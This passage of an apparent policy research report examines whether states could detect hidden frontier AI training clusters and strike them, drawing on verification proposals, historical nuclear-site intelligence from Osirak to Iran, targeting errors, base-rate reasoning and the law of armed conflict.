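In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rely more on tracking chips. Inspectors would count existing chips and follow new ones from the factory, which would need political agreement but little new technology. Secure location features in the chips would take at least two more years. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies could help find undeclared sites, but they consider such searches "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime".

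The two schemes differ in emphasis, but an attacker could not use most of either. Apart from human and cyber sources, it would have only the methods that the schemes' designers trust least. It would also have to keep searching indefinitely, whereas inspectors in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins, because the scheme controls new chips.

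### Comparing the estimates

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that searches may find sites with more than 50,000. This is compatible with a detection floor of 10,000 chips for unconcealed sites, and with doubt about whether concealed sites of up to 100,000 could be found. But the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Koopmanschap and Barten borrowed part of their framework from a treaty proposal that Scher co-wrote, and Scher and Baker both advised on the underwater study.

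Open researchers' experience suggests that sites larger than 10 megawatts can go unnoticed in practice. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many sites below 100 megawatts, which are less likely to make the news, could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts, but it only had to recognize data centers in pictures that somebody had already chosen.

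The floor also depends on which chips the site uses. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Huawei's Horinger campus about 480. A 10-megawatt site could therefore hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with chips like those at Colossus 2, but only about 4,800 with Huawei's. A hidden Chinese cluster using domestic chips should therefore be easier to find than an American one with the same computing capacity.

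Splitting a cluster makes each part harder to find. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, together large enough for a frontier run. If an observer had an independent 10 percent (an invented figure) chance of finding each site, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 percent. One could be enough for an inspector to raise the alarm, but an attacker would find only two sites on average, and the other 18 might keep operating.

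Secrecy also slows a project down. Gan's main example leaves this out by letting the cheater use its whole normal research program. In the model, quadrupling the computing for research doubles its pace, so a hidden cluster with a twenty-fifth of the follower's usual research computing would work at a fifth of the usual pace. In the simple formula, this lengthens the catch-up time from about 15 months to 28. (The full model gives 12 months rather than 15 for the whole program because research speeds up along the way.) The clusters that are hardest to find should therefore also take the longest to catch up, which leaves more time to find them, unless the secret program has better methods than its rival.

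### Moving floors and guessed inputs

As methods improve, training a model of a given capability takes less computing each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold a year, and add that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If both trends continued, a run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 4 megawatts in two years, which is below the floor.

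As chip stocks grow, the largest developers use the extra chips for larger runs, so a rival that wants to match them needs a larger cluster, which is easier to see. An attacker worried about a rival's lead may therefore still have a very large cluster to look for, but one worried about a specific dangerous capability will face a harder search, because the cluster needed to train it will eventually fit into a building that nobody notices. Larger stocks also raise the upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, but could give states time to prepare defenses.

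The inputs to these models vary widely in quality.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment at each size | Manufacturers' designs and a survey of American buildings |
| Recognition of sites above 10 megawatts | One test on known data centers |
| Interruptions in a large training run | Meta's records |
| Heat and sound from an underwater cluster | Rough calculations, with the sound estimate uncertain by 15 decibels either way |
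| Fall in computing needs | An estimate published in 2024 |
| Lag and catch-up time between rivals | A scenario |
| National payoffs and monitoring costs | Chosen for illustration |
| Success of deliberate concealment | Expert judgment |

The last input matters most for the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't based on any measurements, and more recent work hasn't supplied them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance, including a group for finding covert projects, but ranks them by informally assessing their costs and benefits. An exercise in which one team tried to hide a site and another tried to find it would provide better evidence. Wasil and colleagues called for such exercises in 2024, but none of these studies reports one.

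## What was known before strikes on nuclear sites, from Osirak to Iran

Nuclear programs offer evidence about deliberate concealment, because governments have hidden nuclear sites from one another for decades. Other governments have bombed some of those sites, and inspections have sometimes shown how much the attackers knew. Because a government can't target a site it hasn't found, the record makes the attackers' intelligence services look better than they are, but it still includes some large misses.

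### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought its Osirak reactor openly from France, so Israel did not have to discover it. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study of the 1991 air war against Iraq, gives the history. France agreed in 1976 to supply the 70-megawatt (thermal) reactor. It stood at Tuwaitha, where Iraq had run a small Soviet-supplied reactor since 1968. French engineers knew the design, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared.

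Iraq's intentions for the reactor were uncertain. Its fuel was uranium enriched to 93 percent, which Iraq could have diverted to a weapon. Iraq had also bought an estimated 250 tons of uranium concentrate from Brazil, Portugal and Niger, and could have irradiated it in the reactor to make plutonium. With so much oil, Iraq had no obvious need for such a reactor to generate power. These facts justified suspicion, but they did not prove that Iraq would build a bomb. Israel bombed the reactor on June 7, 1981, before it had begun operating.

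Israel could not know how Iraq would respond to the strike. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, Iraq gave up on plutonium and tried to enrich uranium instead, using three methods at once. To protect the new program, it dispersed, hid and hardened the sites and used decoys. Western observers thought the program was mostly dormant until the late 1980s, and learned how large it had become only from inspections after the 1991 war. However long the strike delayed Iraq, it also made the nuclear program much harder for foreigners to follow.

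### Iraq, 1991

On January 16, 1991, just before the United States and its allies began bombing Iraq, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list, Tuwaitha and a uranium mine. By the end of the war they had eight. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty sites involved in the nuclear program, and described sixteen of them as main facilities. Even if all eight targets were among those sites, the planners had identified less than 40 percent of them.

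The table combines the planners' view, from the survey, with the inspectors' findings as summarized by Physics Today (1992). The last row draws on Reuters' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

| Site | What it was for | What the planners thought |
|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Experiments with enrichment and plutonium | A nuclear site, listed from the start |
| Tarmiya | Enriching uranium on an industrial scale | A suspected nuclear site, added later |
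| Ash Sharqat | A duplicate of Tarmiya | Apparently part of the missile program |
| Al Atheer | Designing the bomb | A nuclear site, added in the last days of the war |
| Furat | Work on centrifuges | An ordinary industrial plant, never attacked |

Ash Sharqat was about 85 percent complete when allied aircraft destroyed it, apparently without the planners realizing it was a nuclear site. Furat survived because nobody recognized it. The planners could not have discovered either mistake by checking bomb damage. Wartime assessments counted 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites as successfully destroyed, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, but those assessments covered only the sites on the planners' list.

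Intelligence agencies missed sites partly because they guessed wrong about Iraq's methods. Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them, and the technical details had been public for decades. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* explains that intelligence agencies expected to detect any calutron program early, since the machines are big and use a great deal of energy, and assumed that no country would choose such an outdated method.

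Iraq's secrecy was also effective. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq kept projects strictly separate and gave a single site several organizational names. An analyst who intercepted three names might have looked for three sites. More than 20,000 people worked in the program, about 70 times as many as OpenAI listed as contributors to GPT-4, yet foreign agencies did not learn enough from them to find most of the sites.

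Inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s, but their system was designed to check what a country declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that this older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Inspections at Tuwaitha may even have given false reassurance, because they covered the part of the program Iraq was willing to show.

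Once the bombing started, Iraq moved nuclear fuel and important machinery from the buildings into nearby fields, so even accurate bombing of a known site could miss them. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reports that after the war, Iraqis also stripped foreign machine tools out of buildings to keep them from inspectors.

The search for Iraq's missiles went wrong in a similar way. American intelligence put the number of mobile launchers in the mid-thirties, which the survey describes as reasonably close to the truth. But planners expected Iraq to fire first from fixed launch sites in the west, which it did not use. Knowing roughly how many launchers existed did not help pilots find them, just as a good estimate of China's chip supply would not locate a training run.

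Prewar intelligence was right on one important point, that Iraq did not yet have a usable nuclear weapon. Conclusive evidence that Iraq was developing one for a missile came only in late September 1991, almost seven months after the fighting had stopped, when inspectors on the ground found it during the sixth IAEA inspection.

### Syria, 2007

The best public account of how an intelligence service identified a hidden reactor is a transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Israel had destroyed the building in eastern Syria on September 6, 2007. The following April, American officials explained to reporters what they had known beforehand. The evidence had built up slowly:

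- In 2001 the United States learned that North Korean nuclear organizations were working with senior Syrian officials. Looking back through older reports, analysts concluded that this had probably begun around 1997.
- By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was.
- In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in one region of eastern Syria.
- A search of satellite images then turned up a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates.
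- In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken at ground level, some of them inside the building during construction.

Analysts could not tell from satellite images what the building was. It already looked complete in the only good pictures, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to disguise the outline of the reactor hall. Analysts could see no massive electricity supply or ventilation, and no cooling system, which they considered the most important sign of a reactor. Syria planned to cool the reactor with river water piped to an underground tank.

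The ground photographs showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for its control rods, which closely resembled those of a North Korean reactor. The satellite images showed only a large, box-shaped building in the desert, so analysts needed the photographs to identify it as a reactor. They matched windows, doors and holes in the walls across the two sources to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. The officials would not say how the United States had acquired the photographs, but somebody must have had access to the inside of the building.

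The officials carefully separated what they had seen from what they inferred, a sensible precaution after the mistaken judgment about Iraqi weapons in 2003. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence at the time of the strike that North Korea was helping at that site, and only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons program. They believed that it was, because they could think of no other purpose for it. It had no power lines to carry electricity away and was poorly suited to research. But they had found no plant in the area for extracting plutonium from the used fuel, and a weapons program would have needed one.

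So Israel attacked a building when its function was almost certain but its purpose had to be inferred. The American account does not cover everything Israel knew. The two governments had exchanged intelligence and discussed their options, but the officials said Israel made its own decision.

The analysts reached a firm conclusion only about six years after construction had probably started in 2001. By early August 2007 Syria had finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house. The officials said nothing visible from outside then remained to be done before Syria could start the reactor, although it would probably have needed weeks or months of testing.

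Syria denied that the building was a reactor. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction". But when Syria demolished the ruins in October 2007, it briefly exposed heavy concrete structures that matched the interior photographs. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

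### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By June 2025, Iran's enrichment plants were among the most closely watched buildings in the world. An Iranian exile group had publicly revealed the site at Natanz in 2002. The United States, Britain and France exposed a second site, Fordow, in 2009, while Iran was still building it. IAEA inspectors visited both sites for years. In 2018, Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran.

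Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The attackers easily located the plants that inspectors had been visiting. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged these plants. But two other parts of the program became harder to track.

The first was a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the IAEA on June 12, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached the same judgment. But a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and status remained unknown. In November 2026, 17 months after Iran declared the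 plant, the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The second was the uranium Iran had already enriched. Inspectors' records gave an unusually precise baseline of about 440.9 kilograms when the war began, enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Crellin (2026) reported that almost half of it had been in the Isfahan tunnels, according to the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, and that the tunnel complex was the only target that seemed to have escaped serious damage.

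After the strikes, inspectors could no longer check the bombed sites. Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections there after the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). The agency had to rely on satellite images. On February 27, 2026, it reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The vehicles could have been there to remove uranium, bring in equipment or repair the tunnels, and an image of the entrance would look much the same in each case.

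The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). The second campaign resolved neither question. In April, Grossi said that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, which had been attacked less intensely than in 2025, according to Arab News' *Iran's highly enriched uranium most likely still at Isfahan site* (2026). In June, however, the IAEA reported that it could say nothing about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", as quoted by All Israel News. The two statements are compatible because Grossi was giving a best guess, based largely on where the uranium had been before the war, while the report described what inspectors could confirm.

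American and Israeli intelligence agencies may know more than the IAEA. They have sources that inspectors lack, and they would have good reason to keep quiet if they were watching the stockpile. But inspectors had regularly measured the material until the war, and after that the attackers had to rely on whatever secret sources they had.

### Single buildings and inside sources

Osirak and the Syrian reactor were the clearest intelligence successes, and both were single, fixed buildings that took years to construct. Neither contained a finished product that its owner could carry away. Israel attacked each before it began operating, and did not have to find any other building to stop that reactor from producing plutonium.

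Iraq in 1991 had neither of these features. It had spread its program over many sites, including a duplicate enrichment plant, and it moved material during the war. Iran in 2025 was in between, because its main enrichment plants were fixed and well known but it could move the enriched uranium by truck.

In each case where intelligence was better, someone had also been inside the site. French engineers had worked on Osirak, the Syrian photographs were taken inside the building, and IAEA inspectors had walked through Natanz and Fordow. But before the war in Iraq, neither inspectors nor, as far as the public record shows, spies had reached the country's important hidden sites, and the attackers missed the most there.

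Four cases are too few to prove a rule. The attack on Iraq was also of a different kind, because the allies were fighting a whole army and nuclear sites were only one of many concerns. An attacker planning a single strike on an AI program would presumably study its target more carefully. But more study might not have helped in Iraq, because the planners would first have had to suspect that Furat was more than a factory.

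### Reactors and data centers compared

The features that mattered in these cases look different for AI.

| Feature | Nuclear sites in these cases | Frontier AI sites |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Ranged from a publicly known reactor to a box with no visible cooling | Conspicuous cooling and power equipment at the largest sites, little below about 10 megawatts |
| Number of candidates | One building in Syria, more than twenty sites in Iraq | Hundreds of data centers above 10 megawatts |
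| Civilian twins | Few, and mostly declared to inspectors | Many, often in the same building |
| Movability of the product | Uranium can travel by truck | Weights can be copied over a network |
| Inspection history | Decades at Iran's main plants, none at Iraq's hidden ones | None by a rival or an international agency |

The first row supports a strong argument that AI data centers are easier to find than secret enrichment halls. A centrifuge plant that could supply a small weapons program might use less than a megawatt of electricity. A cluster able to finish a recent frontier run within a year needs about 10 megawatts, and developers now build sites a hundred times larger. The cooling system, which analysts looked for but could not find in Syria, is usually the easiest part of a data center to recognize.

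Supply chains also make a frontier AI cluster easier to find than Iraq's nuclear program was. Iraq could build its program with foreign machine tools and other equipment that had ordinary industrial uses, whereas nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer. A government could keep a frontier cluster out of the news, but it would still need the chips and electricity to run it.

Satellites have also improved since Iraq built its calutrons. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that commercial companies now offer daily high-resolution images and that new thermal sensors can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. A building the size of Tarmiya would probably attract more attention today.

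Intelligence agencies expected Iraq to choose the enrichment method they would have chosen themselves, and they wrongly assumed that nobody would use calutrons. Better satellites would not have corrected that assumption. An analyst who expects a decisive training run to fill one enormous cluster could make the same kind of mistake.

Finding a data center also reveals less about its use than finding the reactor in Syria did. A reactor's hardware largely determines what it can do, so photographs of the control-rod tubes were enough to show that the Syrian building housed a reactor that could make plutonium. Photographs from inside a data center might show the number and type of chips, but not whether they were being used to train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

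An attacker also could not work out the purpose by elimination, as American analysts did with the Syrian reactor, because almost any large AI data center has several plausible ordinary uses. Those analysts had only low confidence about the reactor's purpose, even though it had no power lines. They would have even less evidence about the purpose of a building that serves customers at least some of the time.

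Nuclear monitoring can partly compensate for not knowing a state's intentions. Allison and Herzog note that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that outsiders are unlikely to notice, so monitors concentrate on the earlier steps of enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Every bomb requires one of those materials, and few civilian activities need uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Training a frontier model similarly requires large-scale computing, but an enormous legitimate industry needs it too, so detecting it is a much weaker warning.

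Unlike uranium, model weights can also be copied. If Iran moves a container of uranium out of a tunnel, the tunnel holds less uranium but the total stays the same. Copying weights removes nothing from the original, so an attacker who destroyed every known copy would have no missing quantity to show that another existed.

A missing model is less worrying than missing uranium in one respect, because a frontier model may fall behind its successors within months, while uranium enriched to 60 percent will be just as useful for a weapon in twenty years. This difference matters less if the fear is that a few months' lead could become permanent.

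Baker is fairly optimistic about applying nuclear experience to AI treaties. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although an undiscovered violation would not appear in that record. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying compliance with rules on AI chips could become no worse than those arms-control negotiators have already managed. But this argument depends on states declaring their data centers and letting inspectors in.

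In Iran, everyone at least knew from the inspectors' last count how much enriched uranium they were looking for. No rival government or international agency has made a similar inventory of the chips in a frontier AI data center, or of the models stored there.

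## Strikes and judgments that rested on mistaken identification

In 1991 allied planners failed to find most of Iraq's nuclear sites. An attacker can also make the opposite mistake and bomb a place it has misidentified. American intelligence agencies have some of the world's largest budgets, but they have been wrong about who was behind a site, where it was, what people did there and whether old information was still true.

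| Case | Main error | The reality |
|---|---|---|
| Amiriyah shelter, Baghdad, 1991 | Use | Hundreds of civilians slept there |
| Al-Shifa plant, Khartoum, 1998 | Probably use, and the owner's identity | A factory that made medicines |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | Location | The intended target was 300 meters away |
| Iraq's weapons programs, 2003 | Use and timeliness | Iraq had no stockpiles or active programs |
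| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Timeliness | The building had left military use about a decade earlier |

### Amiriyah and Al-Shifa

Early on February 13, 1991, American aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a bunker in Baghdad's Amiriyah district. The bombs killed several hundred civilians, more than 400 by Iraq's count. Iraq had built the bunker as an air-raid shelter during its war with Iran. According to the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, Iraq had since turned it into a military command center, with camouflage, barbed wire and armed guards. American officials also said they had detected military communications there.

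These signs may all have been real, but they showed only that the building mattered to the Iraqi government. The Pentagon report accepted that civilians spent their nights on an upper level and that the planners did not know this. A daytime photograph would not have shown families who arrived in the evening. Reporters who toured the ruins saw no sign of a command center, so even the building's military use is still disputed.

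The evidence against the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan was weaker. American cruise missiles destroyed it on August 20, 1998, 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. Months earlier, an agent working for the CIA had collected soil near the plant, and a laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. But one sample could not show whether the plant had made the chemical, stored it or had nothing to do with it. A chemist hired by the plant's owner later tested samples from the ruins and found no EMPTA. That test wasn't independent, and it could not prove the first result wrong.

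Officials also believed that Osama bin Laden had a financial interest in the plant. They learned only after the strike that a businessman, Salah Idris, had bought it about five months earlier. The US government froze Idris's American bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued. Officials had at first said they knew of no medicines made at the plant, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine.

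The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that President Clinton and several senior advisers still defended the decision because of the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The plant may conceivably have had some link to chemical weapons, but nobody has been able to show one.

### The embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 staff. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave China the official explanation, published as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999).

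The CIA had the target agency's street address but did not know which building it was. An intelligence officer marked three landmarks with known addresses, each about a mile away, and drew parallel lines from them to the agency's street. The officer wrongly assumed that the numbering on parallel streets matched. The Army teaches this method for finding an approximate position in the field, and Pickering called it "totally inappropriate for precision targeting".

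None of the later checks caught the mistake. American databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), puts that address about four miles away. The list of buildings that NATO should not hit was not compiled independently of the target database and contained the same old address. Reviewers in Europe compared the target's coordinates with a database entry that contained those same coordinates. Satellite images showed an office building without flags or seals.

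The correct address was in the phone book, and American officials had visited the embassy. Tenet described one officer who heard about the target by chance and remembered that the procurement agency was a block away. Three days before the strike, the officer called the task force in Naples, but the warning never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack. Nobody, including this officer, suspected that the building was an embassy.

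Tenet also pointed out that the allies had struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days with very few errors. That is a fair defense of the targeting system in general, but this was the first target that the CIA had proposed and assembled entirely by itself. An attack on an AI developer would also be unusual, so a good record with bridges and barracks might be a poor guide to its accuracy. The New York Times reported in 1999 that the Pentagon's explanation did little to satisfy Chinese officials, many of whom suspected that NATO had hit the embassy on purpose. A country whose data center had just burned down might be equally unwilling to believe it was an accident.

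A large data center is easier to locate than an office with a street number, but an error of a few hundred meters could still lead to identifying the wrong company's site. In Abilene, for example, Microsoft's site is next door to OpenAI's.

### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no active programs. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

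The judgment about Iraq's biological weapons rested almost entirely on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who made up the story about mobile laboratories. German intelligence handled him, and only one American official met him before the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about 100 of his reports without properly vetting him. Some CIA officers came to suspect that he was lying, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his claims in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

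The other judgments had more sources, but analysts misread what they saw. They took certain tanker trucks in satellite images as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, although such trucks also had ordinary uses. The trucks seemed to appear more often, but the commission noted that the United States had also begun photographing the sites more often. Similarly, if a government started photographing a rival's data centers daily, it would see more deliveries and construction even if activity there had not increased.

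In assessing Iraq's nuclear program, the CIA relied heavily on the country's purchases of aluminum tubes, which it thought were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy's centrifuge experts thought other uses were more likely, and the commission agreed, concluding that the tubes were for conventional rockets.

The commission traced many of these errors to a shared assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Analysts assumed this because Iraq had hidden weapons before and the agencies had underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 war. When they found little evidence, they concluded that Iraq was hiding the weapons well. The theory about a secret AI center in Beijing's new military complex has the same weakness. Several agencies agreed about Iraq, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed because they shared the assumption and often the same sources.

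### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the second campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher figures, and there is no final count.

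The school building had once been part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the installation. A satellite image analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the complex had gained separate entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Evidence that could have corrected the record had therefore been freely available for almost nine years.

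The military's inquiry made a preliminary finding that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, created the target coordinates from the outdated information, according to CNN's sources in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that it was unclear who had failed to verify the data. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gave a partial answer by July, reporting that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that information about Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

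In September a UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different explanation. It found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not done enough to check, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Both accounts may be true, since a report about a commander would have seemed more plausible if the database listed the building as military. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

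The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The mission had asked to meet American officials but received no response, according to Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. The head of Central Command told Congress in May only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The officer leading the military inquiry submitted a report in April, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November elections. There is strong public evidence that an American missile hit a working school, but the reasons for the mistake are not yet settled.

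The school's listing had about ten years to go out of date, but information about a data center can become outdated in weeks, as it did when Colossus 1 changed tenants.

### Why most suspects would be innocent

In each of these cases, the agencies had a specific reason to suspect the site. A broad search of data centers would start with much less reason to suspect any particular one, so most of the sites it flagged could easily be false positives even if the method were good. The following numbers are only an illustration.

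Suppose there are 1,000 large facilities, a figure within the range of published estimates for data centers above 10 megawatts, and 5 of them host the run an attacker is looking for. An indicator flags 90 percent of those 5 and 5 percent of the other 995. On average, it flags about 54 facilities, of which 4.5 host the run.

| Evidence required | Right sites flagged | Wrong sites flagged | Share of suspects that are right |
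|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8 percent |
| Two fully independent indicators | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62 percent |
| Three fully independent indicators | 3.6 | 0.1 | 97 percent |
| Two indicators with 80 percent of false alarms in common | 4.1 | 39.8 | 9 percent |

Requiring two independent indicators greatly reduces false alarms, although more than a third of the sites that both flagged would still be harmless. Adding a third indicator would remove nearly all the false alarms. But each indicator misses a tenth of the right sites, so an attacker who required all three would miss 27 percent of them.

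The last row is probably closer to what an attacker would get from outside a site. A large cooling plant, a large substation and a warm roof all result from a site's size, so together they are evidence only that the site is big. A big bitcoin mine or a site that answers chatbot users has all three too, so if it triggers one indicator it will usually trigger the others. In Belgrade, the target database and the list of protected buildings failed together because both had the same old address.

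An attacker would do better to combine evidence with different causes, such as a thermal image and a report from an engineer. It could also narrow the search first. If it knew that all 5 of the right sites were among a particular developer's 50, then 67 percent of the sites flagged by a single indicator of the same quality would be right. But the indicator would probably work less well in that group, because all 50 sites might be large AI data centers, and an indicator that only detected size would flag most of them.

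If only one of the 1,000 sites hosted the run, the odds would be much worse. A site flagged by one indicator would be the right one less than 2 percent of the time, and a site flagged by two independent indicators about 24 percent of the time. No published indicator identifies a decisive run from outside even as well as the one in this example.

### What a wrong strike on a data center would hit

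Hospitals keep patient records on commercial clouds, banks process payments on them, and governments run public services on them. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority. A month earlier, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 of South Korea's public online systems. A missile strike on a data center would do more lasting damage than the Virginia fault, and could also affect people in countries that had no part in the dispute.

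The harm from a strike would depend on the site. Many cloud customers keep copies of their data elsewhere and could recover quickly. A campus built for AI training may hold no hospital records, although hospitals and banks increasingly use AI models that run on similar campuses. The harm would be worst if an attacker mistook an ordinary cloud site for a training site.

A strike would also kill people, because technicians and guards work at data centers day and night, and thousands of construction workers may be on a campus where some halls are already running. A cyberattack would be less likely to kill them, but it could still cut off service to the site's customers.

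### The duty to verify

The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It applies to the conduct of armed conflict, while the UN Charter governs whether a state may use force in the first place. The protocol sets out several duties that bear on identification:

- Article 52(2) allows attacks only on military objectives. An object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
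- Article 52(3) deals with doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is making such a contribution. The attacker must presume that it is not. The article gives places of worship, homes and schools as examples.
- Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.
- Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

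China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Just Security notes that the duty to verify is widely recognized as binding custom. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also included a presumption of civilian status.

Which precautions are feasible before a strike depends on the time and information available. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right for a fixed building that anyone could look up. If a training run might finish next week, an attacker could claim that it had no time for more checks, but a deadline doesn't remove the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt.

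Lawyers disagree about when a mistaken attack becomes a crime. The UN mission called the Minab strike a war crime because, in its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. Just Security, writing while the military inquiry was still preliminary, thought that a targeting error based on old data would fall short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires. It made a partial exception for commanders who had received a specific warning. The database warnings that Cohen later reported were apparently about the age of the data in general, so they may not count as specific. But they make it harder to argue that nobody knew of the risk. An analyst's note that a data center had only a 60 percent chance of being the right one could have the same effect.

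Even if an attacker were certain that a data center hosted the run, striking it might still be unlawful. A commercial data center is normally civilian, and a model that might give its owner a decisive advantage next year is not obviously contributing to military action now. The attacker might have a better argument if the site also did military work, and the Pentagon does buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The attacker would then have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which would require knowing who else was using the building.

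## Judging damage and delay after an attack

An attacker that found the right building and hit it would next want to know how much time it had gained, partly to decide whether to attack again. American military doctrine divides damage assessment into three steps:

- Physical damage is what the attack broke. Photographs can often show it within hours.
- Functional damage is what the target can no longer do, and for how long. A building with a hole in its roof may still work, and one that looks intact may not.
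- The effect on the whole system is how far the loss sets back the owner's program. It depends on what the owner has elsewhere and what it does next.

Each step is less certain than the one before because it relies on the earlier step and adds facts that are harder to observe. For example, on June 23, 2025, the day after the American strike on Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, IAEA director Rafael Grossi said that craters were visible but that nobody could yet fully assess the damage underground. He expected it to be "very significant" because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration. He was inferring the damage to the centrifuges, since only the craters had been observed. Estimates of how long Iran would need to recover are still disputed.

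### Iran: months or years

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) produced its first estimate within about a day of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear program. It put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, or less than six months, according to the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests*. Within days, other officials gave very different estimates.

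| Who | Estimate | What it measured |
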